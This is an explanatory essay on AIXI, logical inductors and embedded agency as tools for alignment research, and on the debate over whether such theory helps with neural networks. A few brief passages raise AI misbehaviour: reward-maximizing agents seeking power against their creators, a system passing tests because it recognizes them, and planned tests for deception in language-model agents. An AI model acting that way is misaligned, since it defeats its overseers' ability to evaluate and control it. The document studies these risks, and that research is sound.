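# Idealized agent models such as AIXI and logical inductors as a method of alignment research

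## What AIXI and logical inductors are, and what they leave out

An idealized agent model is a mathematical description of a reasoner or decision-maker that leaves out practical limits such as memory and computing time. The two that matter most in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, are AIXI and the logical inductor. Marcus Hutter published AIXI in 2000. It is an agent that plans to get as much reward as possible in any environment a computer program could produce. In 2016, five researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, introduced the logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time.

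No computer can run AIXI, and a logical inductor is far too slow to use. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction is a precedent for studying them anyway. No computer can run it either, but its basic method is to consult many experts, reward the accurate ones and penalize complexity, and Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues point out in *Logical Induction* (2016) that this method is now common in statistics and machine learning. Agent foundations is research that seeks a mathematical account of what agents, beliefs, goals and decisions are.

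### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Solomonoff induction predicts the next bit in a stream by treating every computer program as a hypothesis about where the stream comes from. A program of length ℓ bits starts with weight $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves its weight. The predictor discards every program whose output disagrees with the data so far, then combines the remaining programs' predictions for the next bit in proportion to their weights.

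This predicts as well as any computable method, apart from a fixed amount of error. Each such method is itself one of the programs in the mixture, and its positive weight limits how far the mixture can fall behind it. However, nobody can carry out the procedure, because some programs run forever without printing another bit, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance.

Hutter joined this predictor to a planner. At each step the agent sends out an action and receives an observation and a reward. In the notation of Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by two MIRI researchers, the action at step $k$ is

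$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[ r_k + \cdots + r_m \right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1..o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easier to read from right to left. Each program $q$ is a candidate for the whole environment, and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. The condition under the last sum picks out the programs that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, print exactly the observations $o$ and rewards $r$ in question. Adding up their weights gives the Solomonoff weight of that whole history. The square bracket holds the total reward from the present step, $k$, to the last step the agent considers, $m$. Each sum to the left of the bracket averages over what the environment might send back, and each maximum takes the best action given what has come back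 by then. The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the best action rather than its value.

In a simple example, two programs fit everything AIXI has seen, one 3 bits long and the other 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which normalize to 0.8 and 0.2. (AIXI's formula skips the normalizing, which scales every action's score by the same factor and so doesn't change the choice.) AIXI has one decision left. Action L gives a reward of 1 only if the first program is the true environment, and action R gives a reward of 3 only if the second is. L scores 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and R scores 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so AIXI takes L. If an observation contradicted the first program before this decision, that program's weight would drop to zero, and AIXI would take R, which would score 3 against 0 for L.

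With two decisions left, the nesting of sums and maximums starts to matter, because the first reward reveals which program is running. Opening with L and then playing the better action scores 0.8 × (1 + 1) + 0.2 × (0 + 3) = 2.2. Opening with R scores 0.8 × (0 + 1) + 0.2 × (3 + 3) = 2.0. A fixed plan to play L twice would score only 1.6. AIXI does better than the fixed plan because its second choice can depend on the first reward. For the same reason, it will sometimes explore by taking an action with a low immediate reward to learn from the result.

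Because some programs in AIXI's definition stop producing output partway through, the agent's probabilities for what comes next can add up to less than 1. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) ask what the missing probability means. One reading treats it as the chance that the interaction ends, a kind of death. In their example, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the interaction each time. The reward at step $t$ is multiplied by $2^{-t}$, so always choosing action 1 is worth 1, and always choosing action 2 is worth only 2/3. But Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tracks any real danger, and they find it just as natural to treat it as ignorance. Their larger aim is a version of AIXI that can pursue goals other than an external reward.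 They note that an agent that maximizes reward would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose to give it.

### Logical uncertainty and the market for sentences

AIXI may not know which program is its environment, but unlike real reasoners, it always knows what each program does. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a computer whose algorithm you know but whose output you don't. You may have missed the coin toss that set its input, in which case you have to go and look. Or the computer may be working out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, and you haven't done the calculation, in which case you can only find out by thinking. The second kind of uncertainty is called logical uncertainty. It concerns facts that already follow from what you know but take too long to work out.

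Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematical facts, such as a particular digit of pi. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is 7. In logic, any statement implies a mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is 7. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

The classic argument for obeying the laws of probability is that a bookmaker could otherwise sell you a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses you money whatever happens. This standard is unattainable for mathematical beliefs, because a bookmaker who knows one theorem that you don't can take your money. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken it by allowing their reasoner to lose some bets, as long as no *efficient* betting strategy can win an unlimited amount from it while risking only a limited amount.

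"Logical Induction" makes this exact by setting up a market. Each day the market lists prices between 0 and 1 for sentences in a formal language, such as the language of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. A share in a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 0.75 amounts to a probability of 75%. A deductive process, which is a slow theorem-prover, runs alongside the market and releases a growing list of proved sentences. By day $n$ it might have released everything provable in at most $n$ characters. The traders are programs, and on day $n$ each has computing time polynomial in $n$ to write down its orders, which must vary continuously with the prices.

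To value a trader whose shares are still unsettled, Garrabrant and colleagues calculate what its cash and shares would be worth in every "world" consistent with the theorems released so far. A world assigns true or false to each sentence, and consistency here means consistency in propositional logic only, which a computer can check. A trader exploits the market if these valuations, over all days and all such worlds, stay above some fixed number but have no upper limit. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits.

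Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day runs a limited risk until the proof arrives, then gains 50 cents a day forever. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B alone. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost 5 dollars, and once the proof of "A or B" appears, they are worth at least 10 dollars in every remaining world. If the market keeps offering those prices, the trader exploits it without knowing what A and B are about.

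### How the algorithm sets its prices

The orders depend on the prices, which in turn have to be set so that the orders make no money. For example, a sentence could state that its own price today is below 50 cents. It would be true and worth a dollar if priced at 49 cents, but false and worth nothing at 50. A trader that could switch from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents would make money at any price the market set. The continuity rule excludes that trader, because a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

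The algorithm first uses this on a single trader. A map takes any list of prices, adds to each price the number of shares the trader would order at those prices, and clips the result to lie between 0 and 1. This map is continuous from a cube to itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only shares priced at a dollar and sells only shares priced at zero, so it cannot profit in any world. For example, if a trader orders 0.6 − $p$ shares at price $p$, the map sends every price to 0.6, where the trader orders nothing. The algorithm searches by brute force for fractional prices close enough to a fixed point that the trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$, which adds up to less than a dollar over all time.

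The algorithm deals with every efficient trader at once by combining them into one large trader. It lists them all, admits one more each day, caps their losses with budgets, and adds their orders together with weights that shrink by powers of two. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the large trader could too, because it holds a fixed fraction of that trader's position and can lose at most 2 dollars on the rest. But the fixed-point prices keep the large trader's winnings below a dollar, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

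### Why a far-off digit of pi gets a price of 0.1

Consider a series of sentences, one for each day, of the form "this far-off digit of pi is 7", where the positions grow so fast that no efficient program can compute the digit in time. The deductive process eventually proves or disproves each sentence. Suppose the market keeps pricing the new sentence at 0.2.

A trader sells one share for 20 cents, waits until the digit is known, pays out a dollar if it is a 7, and then sells another. If one digit in ten is a 7, a thousand settled sales bring in 200 dollars and cost about 100. The trader never has more than one bet open, and because the proportion of sevens converges to a tenth, bad luck at the start can cost it only a finite amount. The trader exploits the market because its worth is bounded below but can grow without limit.

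A logical inductor therefore cannot price these sentences at 0.2 infinitely often. The same argument rules out any price that stays a fixed distance above 0.1, and a trader who buys rules out prices that stay a fixed distance below it. So the price of each day's new sentence must approach 0.1 as the days go on. Later, when the digit is known, the price of that sentence moves to 0 or 1.

In the full proof, the trader phases in its selling so that its trades vary continuously with prices. The proof also assumes that sevens turn up a tenth of the time in every subsequence of pi's digits that an efficient strategy that tracks prices could pick out. If an efficient strategy could find a subsequence where sevens had a different frequency, a trader would use it, and the market's prices would have to reflect that pattern instead.

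### What the criterion guarantees, and what it does not

Garrabrant and colleagues prove their other results in much the same way. They suppose the market lacks some good property, then construct a trader that would profit from the lack. The price of every sentence converges, because otherwise a trader could buy low and sell high forever. In the limit the prices are coherent, meaning that theorems are priced at 1, contradictions are priced at 0, and the prices together form a probability distribution over all the consistent ways the mathematics could turn out.

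Even a procedure that starts every sentence at 0 and raises it to 1 when a proof arrives will get the theorems right in the end. More surprisingly, if a program can quickly list a sequence of theorems, the logical inductor's price for the $n$th theorem on day $n$ approaches 1 as $n$ grows, however long the proofs are. This can happen long before the deductive process reaches the theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

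Logical inductors are also calibrated, provided the relevant proportions converge. For example, among the decidable sentences in a series to which an inductor assigns probabilities near 80%, the proportion that are true then converges to about 80%. If the sentences' truth values are correlated in ever larger clusters, the proportion may not converge, and calibration can look very poor for long stretches.

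Logical inductors also have a property called self-trust. If a logical inductor conditions on the fact that it will later assign a sentence a probability above 95%, it now assigns that sentence a probability of roughly 95% or more. The exception is sentences about its own beliefs, where trusting its future probabilities would be a mistake. For example, in a series of sentences that each assert that their own probability that day is below 80%, the assigned probabilities approach 80% until no efficient trader can predict whether they will fall above or below it.

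The limiting beliefs allow for more possibilities than Solomonoff's predictor does. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) state in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of the work, that these beliefs give every finite string of bits at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's method gives it. The beliefs also give positive probability to some infinite sequences that his method rules out.

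All of this holds only eventually. *Logical Induction* proves that a logical inductor remains one after its prices are changed on finitely many days, even if every price on day 23 is set to zero. The criterion therefore implies nothing about the quality of the beliefs on any particular day. Nor can anyone compute how long to wait, because a computable bound on how fast the prices of theorems approach 1 would give a way to decide which sentences are provable, which no algorithm can do. The paper describes the running time as "abysmal" and says that logical inductors are "not intended for practical use".

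A logical inductor also doesn't decide how to act or what to reason about. Someone who wants its probability for Goldbach's conjecture can't direct its computation to that question. And it isn't guaranteed to give sensible answers about what would follow if something false were true, which matters for any agent that has to weigh actions it will not take.

### Alexei, Emmy and the agent inside the world

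AIXI does make decisions, but from outside its environment. Demski and Garrabrant use two characters to explain how an agent outside its environment differs from one inside it. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy is part of the real world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same material. She has no clearly defined input and output channels, and she can change how she herself works, for better or worse.

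AIXI is a theory of Alexei. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents dualistic, and they call Emmy's situation embedded agency. They say that AIXI lets them feel they really understand how Alexei works, and they want that kind of understanding for Emmy. They divide what is missing into four areas, which they stress are tangled together:

- Decision theory: how an agent can compare its options when its own choice is just another fact about the world.
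- Embedded world-models: how an agent can reason well about a world too big to fit inside it. Logical uncertainty belongs here.
- Robust delegation: how an agent can build a more intelligent successor, or turn into one, without losing its original goals.
- Subsystem alignment: how an agent can search for solutions without creating parts of itself that work against the whole.

In decision theory, an agent that knows its own source code can make a bad choice because of what it proves about itself. Suppose such an agent is offered a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill. If it can prove that taking the 5 yields more than taking the 10, it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10. Suppose also that it could prove the statement "if I take the 5 I get 5, and if I take the 10 I get 0". It would find the proof and take the 5. The first half of the statement would then be true, and so would the second,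 since in logic an "if" with a false condition always counts as true. So if the statement is provable, it is true, and the agent's own logic can prove this. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can prove the statement itself. The proof therefore exists, and with enough time to search, the agent finds it and takes the 5. AIXI avoids this problem because its formula treats each action as a free input to a program that doesn't contain the agent.

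AIXI cannot represent a world that contains it. Its hypotheses are all the computable environments, but AIXI itself is uncomputable, so no program $q$ in the formula can reproduce a world with AIXI in it. The results showing that AIXI performs well assume a computable environment, so they don't apply to two AIXI agents that interact, since each is part of the other's environment. A smaller, computable agent built on the same plan has a similar problem, because an agent that holds a complete model of its world must be bigger than that world and so cannot be in it.

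*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), by Hutter and a group mostly at Google, repairs part of this. It describes agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations, and whose hypotheses are whole universes that include the agent. For the predictions to converge on the truth, the true universe has to be among the hypotheses, a condition known as a grain of truth. The paper meets this condition with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may consult the same device, and that answers at random where any definite answer would contradict itself. Two identical agents of this kind can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. They can cooperate because each treats its own choice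 as evidence about its twin's, whereas standard game theory would have both defect. The agents still start from a Solomonoff prior over every computable universe, so no computer can run them, and Emmy's problem of reasoning about a world larger than herself remains.

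## The case for studying agents that cannot be built

MIRI's researchers studied AIXI and logical inductors for the sake of "deconfusion", and never expected anyone to run either one. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018), who then led the institute, describes deconfusion as getting to where people can "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

### Deconfusion and its record

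Soares's first example is infinity. At ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By twenty he understood, though he was a lesser mathematician than they were, because he had learned concepts that Georg Cantor and others developed after 1700. Cantor compared infinite collections by pairing off their members. If you add eight items to an endless list, you can still pair the new list with the old one, item for item, so the size stays the same, and subtracting infinity from infinity has no single answer.

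His other main example is Michael Faraday, who had sound intuitions about electricity and magnetism but could pass them on only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and condensed it into three lines of equations, which other physicists could learn and build on. Soares thinks MIRI's research is, at best, at the stage of Faraday's notes.

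Soares says that "optimization" and "aiming", two of the ideas that matter most for AI, are still confused, and that he would have to be careful to avoid nonsense if pressed to explain them. He has similar trouble with the idea of reasoning about the real world. The chess program Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo reason only about a board, so they seem unlikely to take over the world however much computing power they get. Some dangers seem to arise only when a system reasons about reality as a whole. But ancient humans reasoned well about the world without knowing that physical equations describe it. Soares can't say why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits counts as a model of reality when a chessboard doesn't, so he can't state that part of the alignment problem precisely.

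Nobody has to settle such questions before building a powerful AI. Evolution produced human intelligence without a theory of intelligence. It selected for passing on genes, but people pursue things that were only correlated with that, so they eat ice cream and use birth control. Soares fears that gradient descent, which trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its numbers to improve a score, could similarly produce a very capable system whose internal goals differ from the ones its designers trained it for. This is a good reason to think that people can build capable AI before they understand it, but a weaker reason to study idealized agents in particular, since someone could accept all of it and seek that understanding by studying trained networks.

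Soares rests part of his case for MIRI's approach on its record. He credits the institute with contributing to:

- the recognition that accidents with advanced AI are a serious risk, and that an aligned AI is at least possible in theory;
- early statements of problems such as corrigibility (getting an AI to accept correction) and the Löbian obstacle, which stands in the way of a reasoner that tries to trust a more powerful one;
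- timeless, updateless and functional decision theory, which deal with agents that others can copy or predict;
- logical induction and reflective oracles;
- smaller results, such as programs that cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

MIRI stated some of these problems but did not solve them. Logical induction is the easiest case to judge. Soares writes that a few years earlier, nobody could write down any theory of how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, even in principle, and now somebody can. He cares more about that change than about any theorem or algorithm in the paper. He admits that machine learning researchers don't use logical induction, but says they aren't supposed to. He also concedes that outsiders have to judge MIRI's progress mostly from abstract arguments, with few demonstrations. That makes much of the record hard to check, because the main evidence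 that researchers have resolved a confusion is that they feel less confused.

Soares describes two ways success might eventually matter to engineers. One resembles interval arithmetic, in which a computer calculates a lower and an upper bound for each result instead of a single number. This doesn't speed up the calculation, but it guarantees that the error is no larger than the user assumed. The other resembles probability theory. A programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about probability, but the people who discovered machine learning relied on it heavily.

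An earlier post, MIRI's *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* (2015), compares the research to working out how to fire a cannonball into orbit around a perfectly round Earth with no air. A real trip to the Moon would use a rocket, but people who can't solve the easier cannonball problem aren't ready to plot the rocket's course. MIRI's own simplified problem is to program an extremely powerful computer, supplied with an automated factory and a great deal of money, so that it reliably makes as much diamond as possible. MIRI held that solving this problem would complete a large share of alignment research, because much of the difficulty lies in getting an autonomous system to pursue any chosen goal reliably.

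### Looking for better concepts

People who hear about logical uncertainty often ask what would go wrong in a real AI if nobody solved it. Garrabrant and Demski answer this sort of question in MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities*, the last post in their series on embedded agency. They don't link most research problems directly to particular failures. For example, they don't expect a future system to do harm by being "too Bayesian", or anyone to write one in second-order logic.

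Garrabrant and Demski argue that today's basic concepts of agency fit Alexei, who is outside his world, but don't transfer well to Emmy, who is inside hers. One example of the mismatch is logical uncertainty, which the standard theories of rational agents leave out. They expect the mismatch to get worse as AI systems get smarter, and they think developers who build powerful optimizers shouldn't have to rely on ill-fitting concepts or resort to brute-force search and trial and error instead. They also doubt that developers will find better concepts simply by making systems more capable, since evolution built human brains without finding any.

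In a comment on *Embedded Agents*, the first post in the series, Garrabrant compared agent foundations to science and other alignment research to engineering. Other researchers make a plan for a safe AI, look for flaws and try to fix them, while he tries to accumulate understanding until the problem looks easier. He illustrates this, imperfectly by his own account, with a puzzle about getting a fixed number of simple robots through an arbitrary maze. When he gave it to Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, Hubinger proposed solutions and tried to break them. Garrabrant's own approach was to prove everything he could about the robots until he had proved that he had a solution. He thinks this kind of work is more likely to help if powerful AI is a long way off, and that it should also survive large changes in the field.

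*Agent foundations*, a later defense of the field, explains why its researchers do so few experiments. It argues that agents are a real phenomenon, but that what makes something an agent doesn't depend on what it is made of, so researchers can study agents mostly with mathematics. It also acknowledges that they are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones. With so few experiments, they have few ways to discover that they have picked the wrong one.

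### Why the agent takes the 5 dollars

The full reasoning of the agent that takes 5 dollars when it could have 10 shows what this research looks like in practice. The agent is a program, $A$, that outputs 5 or 10. The universe is another program, $U$, which outputs whatever $A$ outputs as the agent's payoff. Each program can refer to the other's source code. As before, $A$ searches at length for a proof that taking the 5 pays more, and takes the 10 only if it finds none. Most people reading this code would expect the search to fail, because 5 is less than 10.

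Let $P$ be the sentence

$$(A = 5 \rightarrow U = 5)\ \wedge\ (A = 10 \rightarrow U = 0)$$

and let $\Box P$ mean that $P$ has a proof. In these symbols, the argument from *Embedded Agency* takes three steps:

1. If $P$ has a proof, $A$ finds it and outputs 5, which $U$ copies. Both halves of $P$ are then true, the second because its condition, $A = 10$, is false.
2. Step 1 uses only the two source codes, so the agent's own proof system can follow it and prove $\Box P \rightarrow P$.
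3. By Löb's theorem, $P$ therefore does have a proof, and $A$ takes the 5.

The short proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence $S$ that refers to itself and amounts to "if $S$ has a proof, then $P$". Suppose that $S$ has a proof. The system can then prove what $S$ states, and by checking the proof, it can also prove that $S$ has one. From these two results it can prove $P$. But the system can already prove that if $P$ has a proof, $P$ is true. So if $S$ has a proof, then $P$. That is what $S$ states, so this reasoning is a proof of $S$. Since $S$ has a proof, $P$ follows.

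Whatever a 10-dollar bill is worth, the sentence "If $A$ takes the 10, it gets 0" is true only because $A$ never takes the 10, and $A$ never takes the 10 because it has proved that sentence. More thinking doesn't help, and experience doesn't either, because the agent never sees the payoff that would correct it.

The code searches only for proofs that favor the 5. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent without this bias, which accepts any proof about the payoffs and checks short proofs first. In this simple universe it takes the 10, because there is a short proof that the 10 pays 10. But if the universe is a more complicated program that provably does the same thing, the direct proofs of the payoffs get longer while the spurious ones hardly do, so the agent can find a spurious one first.

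Probabilities don't remove the difficulty either. To find the expected payoff of an action, an agent normally assumes that it takes the action, which means dividing by the probability that it will. If it knows it won't take the action, that probability is zero and the expected payoff is undefined. The agent could allow for a small chance of hardware failure, but then it may judge the action by what happens during a failure. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent always takes the left path because it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits and made it insane, so it learns nothing about the right path itself. The agent could instead try every action occasionally, but this works only if it faces similar choices often enough to learn from them, and some actions, such as switching itself off, allow no second try.

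Hiding the agent's source code from its proof system would block step 2. However, a commenter on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* observes that one such proposal works by restoring a barrier between the agent's decisions and everything else, which makes Emmy an agent separate from her environment, like Alexei.

People constantly think about what would have happened if they had acted differently, and they take the 10 dollars. The example shows that nobody has a general formal account of how to do this. An agent that can prove what it will do has to reason sensibly about logically impossible alternatives, which most existing theories of counterfactuals don't cover. *Embedded Agency* lists this as an open problem, and it remains open because the attempted repairs have failed. The example also shows that a sensible-looking design can fail for a reason its designer would probably miss. It doesn't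 predict how today's AI systems will fail, because they don't choose their actions by searching for proofs about their own source code.

### Demski's work on trust

Demski has since given puzzles like this a lower priority. On his page for MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, he says he now wants to model something closer to what happens at the leading AI companies. He uses one logical inductor to represent the progress of human science and philosophy and another to represent the progress of AI, and asks when one should trust the other. Logical inductors suit this question because, like people and real AI systems, they haven't worked out all the consequences of what they know.

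He still thinks safety needs theory, because a safety technique is only as good as the argument that it is safe. He wants researchers to state their assumptions and connect them rigorously, not to prove absolute safety from no assumptions, which is impossible. He thinks even the best current arguments, for danger and for safety, are too informal. In another version of his MATS page, he argues against relying on experiments alone, because intelligent agents can break otherwise reliable patterns, often on purpose. For example, a system might behave well in every test because it recognizes the tests. This is a stronger reason for theory than the claim that researchers are confused, because it would still apply if they had plenty of data.

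*Understanding trust project update*, from January 2026, describes how Demski's model of trust has changed. A paper drafted in 2024 treated self-modification as a special kind of action with known and certain effects. Its 2025 successor allows that any action might disrupt the agent's own computation, which is closer to Emmy's situation. Demski calls this an incremental improvement. He hopes that new work on concepts by the researcher Sam Eisenstat will soon make it possible to define agency and corrigibility formally. He had also published some ideas for machine learning research and found someone interested in trying experiments on them.

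### Wyeth's defense of AIXI

Demski and Garrabrant use AIXI mainly as a foil, a clear theory of an agent unlike Emmy. Cole Wyeth, Hutter's co-author, thinks this undervalues AIXI. In *AIXI Agent foundations*, a series of posts, he argues that the theory of AIXI should be a central paradigm for the field. Critics usually describe AIXI's limitations informally, but Wyeth wants to state them exactly within the theory. He expects that many can be fixed there or never arise in practice.

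One of these criticisms is the anvil problem. AIXI assigns zero probability to being part of its environment, so a machine that approximated it might drop an anvil on its own computer. Wyeth replies that nobody has convincingly shown that an approximation would do this, and he has proposed a small extension of AIXI to prevent it. He adds that humans managed for thousands of years while believing that their minds were separate from the physical world, and that the standard training of language models doesn't address embeddedness either. He also looked for a solid proof that AIXI can't work as an embedded agent and couldn't find one, so he and Hutter investigated the question themselves. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth, 2025) reports both positive and negative results.

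Wyeth also disputes the premise of deconfusion. In *We are confused about agency*, he gives a probability of about 65% that "confused" is the wrong word to describe researchers' knowledge of agency. Statistics, economics, game theory and learning theory already share powerful concepts for describing agents. He suspects that agency resembles biological life, which has some common principles but takes many intricate forms. He accepts that researchers are still confused about some specific questions, such as what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it.

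One commenter replying to Wyeth thinks that known flaws in the standard theory of rational choice are clues to a much better theory. As an analogy, the commenter imagines someone telling physicists before Einstein that their equations for space and time already made accurate predictions. Wyeth answers that he sees no reason to expect an elegant theory of agents with limited computing power, and that AI safety is an engineering problem, which people usually solve by overcoming specific barriers. A broad search for new concepts makes sense if a clean theory of limited agents exists, and Wyeth's narrower approach looks better if it doesn't, but so far neither side can show whether it does.

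Wyeth now runs AIXI Labs, a London nonprofit announced in July 2026, with Hutter as research director and Aram Ebtekar as founding research scientist. It aims to strengthen the technical case that superintelligent AI threatens human survival, and to develop safety measures based on theory. Its researchers plan to describe risks and safety measures in terms of variants of AIXI, so that they can prove results about them. They then plan to adapt the most promising ideas to agents based on language models and test them. Michael Cohen's research, which gives safety guarantees for conservative variants of AIXI, is a model for this work. AIXI Labs has also advertised for a scientist to test whether risks that the theory predicts, such as deception and power-seeking, appear in language-model agents under realistic conditions.

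The lab chose AIXI partly because its environments can contain traps, which are mistakes an agent can never undo. Textbook theories of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, assume that traps don't exist. But an agent that acts on people's behalf while they are still teaching it has to avoid some mistakes without first making them. Wyeth provisionally regards AIXI as the simplest model rich enough to capture the problems of aligning a superintelligence.

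The lab's results about AIXI apply to real systems only if those systems resemble AIXI in the relevant ways. The lab believes that agents that keep learning from rewards over long periods become more like some version of AIXI as they grow more powerful, but it admits that this claim needs to be more rigorous. A commenter on the announcement agrees that someone could define a series of agents that behaves this way, but sees little reason to expect it of the systems companies build. AIXI simply maximizes its reward, whereas developers use rewards to signal the behavior they want. They currently train a model to predict data, then reward it over short episodes, which are relatively easy to judge. The commenter expects developers to move to longer tasks only if the signal keeps working. If the commenter is right, the lab's theorems about AIXI will still be true, but they may describe a kind of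 system that nobody builds. The planned experiments could provide some evidence on this.

Wyeth is moving away from theory pursued out of curiosity and toward direct safety research. In the announcement, he says he increasingly expects superintelligence to arrive soon, partly because his earlier view of the limits of language models led to poor predictions. Garrabrant thought agent foundations was least likely to help if superintelligence arrived soon.

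## The case that the theory does little for neural networks

In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, reported a strong consensus among its advisers about MIRI's theory. They thought it was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to world-changing AI within 20 years. Half of that time has now passed, and the leading AI systems are neural networks.

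Many critics of MIRI's approach favor prosaic alignment, which means working on AI built with today's machine-learning methods without waiting for new basic theory. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo (2026), who defends agent foundations, separates the prediction behind prosaic alignment from the research strategy. The prediction was that people could get close to human-level AI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Ngo thinks it has proved correct, but he doesn't think this settles which research to do. Later in the piece, he argues that alignment researchers taking this practical approach helped the three leading AI companies push toward human-level AI.

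### Dewey's numbers

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research. Part of that research was highly reliable agent design (HRAD), MIRI's name for its search for a complete, principled description of reasoning and decision-making. In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (Dewey, 2017), he doubted that HRAD would make it possible to describe what an advanced AI is doing well enough to be confident that it is aligned. He agreed with MIRI that people should be very worried about an advanced AI if nobody can describe it that well, that some design mistakes would be catastrophic, and that AIXI is unsatisfying as an account of how an AI should reason.

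Dewey gave about a 20% chance that mature HRAD work would significantly help researchers build aligned AI by the time anyone could build advanced AI, supposing they did little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% because other research might succeed and leave HRAD with little to add, and he considered the lower figure the relevant one for funding decisions. Both figures assume that HRAD reaches maturity, so they don't account for how likely MIRI was to finish it.

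He said these numbers reflected his views at the time, and he thought it very likely that parts of his assessment were wrong. He also thought it would be a mistake to give MIRI's more hopeful view a probability as low as 1%, given how carefully its staff had thought about the problem. Even at 10%, he wanted someone to fund some HRAD work because few others would, and he thought MIRI was already about the right size for it.

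### The missing example

Dewey could find no case in which a complete set of axioms for some aspect of reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system, or design a system that avoided one. AIXI and Solomonoff induction, the closest existing work to HRAD, didn't seem to have helped with this either. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told him that AIXI inspired their work, but MIRI was promising much more than inspiration. If HRAD was going to apply to advanced AI, and advanced AI was going to resemble the systems of 2017, he would have expected some early results to apply to those systems already.

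Soares replied in the comments under Dewey's assessment, largely accepting the point about AIXI but explaining it differently. He said AIXI combines ideas the field already used, such as complexity penalties and searching through a tree of possible moves, and that the combination adds little for someone who knows the parts. He offered Thomas Bayes, Claude Shannon and Alan Turing as better examples of useful basic theory.

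In a 2015 essay he cited, MIRI illustrated its approach with the history of computer chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, and chess moves don't. In 1950, Claude Shannon explained how a computer could play perfect chess by searching the tree of possible games. It took another 46 years for a program, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion. Deep Blue couldn't search the whole tree, but its designers needed the concept of a game tree. MIRI made a similar point about probability theory, which engineers can use to see that a system can never learn something to which it initially gives zero probability.

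These precedents don't show that HRAD will be useful in the same way, and they don't refute Dewey's observation. Nine years later, a commenter on *What just happened?* still saw little connection between agent foundations and the AI that companies are building. The commenter came up with the main result behind the programs that cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, and values the field as "extremely fun" mathematics and philosophy. This objection is about results so far, so a single good application would do much to answer it.

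### What survives approximation

Shannon's chess method still works when a programmer limits it to looking fewer moves ahead, though the program plays worse. Dewey thought HRAD might not scale down like this. Engineers would have to replace its ideal procedures with approximations, and there might be no principled way to do so, or the approximations might lose most of the properties that made the ideal attractive. He had gathered no evidence on the question.

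One of Open Philanthropy's advisers had raised a similar problem with "Inductive Coherence", a forerunner of logical induction. The paper's criterion allows a system with limited computing time to be certain of something it hasn't proved, as long as more computing would eventually correct it. The adviser wanted to know whether a fixed system behaves reasonably, and gave double Q-learning as an example of research that helps with this. Q-learning, a popular way to train agents from rewards, systematically overestimates how good situations are. Researchers developed double Q-learning to correct this, and it also improved the performance of deep neural networks. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed that such work was worthwhile, but expected other machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI.

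Another adviser expected real agents to rely on heuristics and so avoid the paradoxes that trouble agents reasoning by proof. Soares replied that if heuristics approximate something that wouldn't work, they probably won't work well either. This is a good reason to study how ideal agents fail. But it doesn't answer Dewey, who asked whether an approximation keeps the ideal's strengths. An approximation could easily inherit the ideal's flaws and lose its guarantees. Dewey's objection applies to the whole method, since anyone who studies agents with unlimited computing power must eventually apply the results to real ones.

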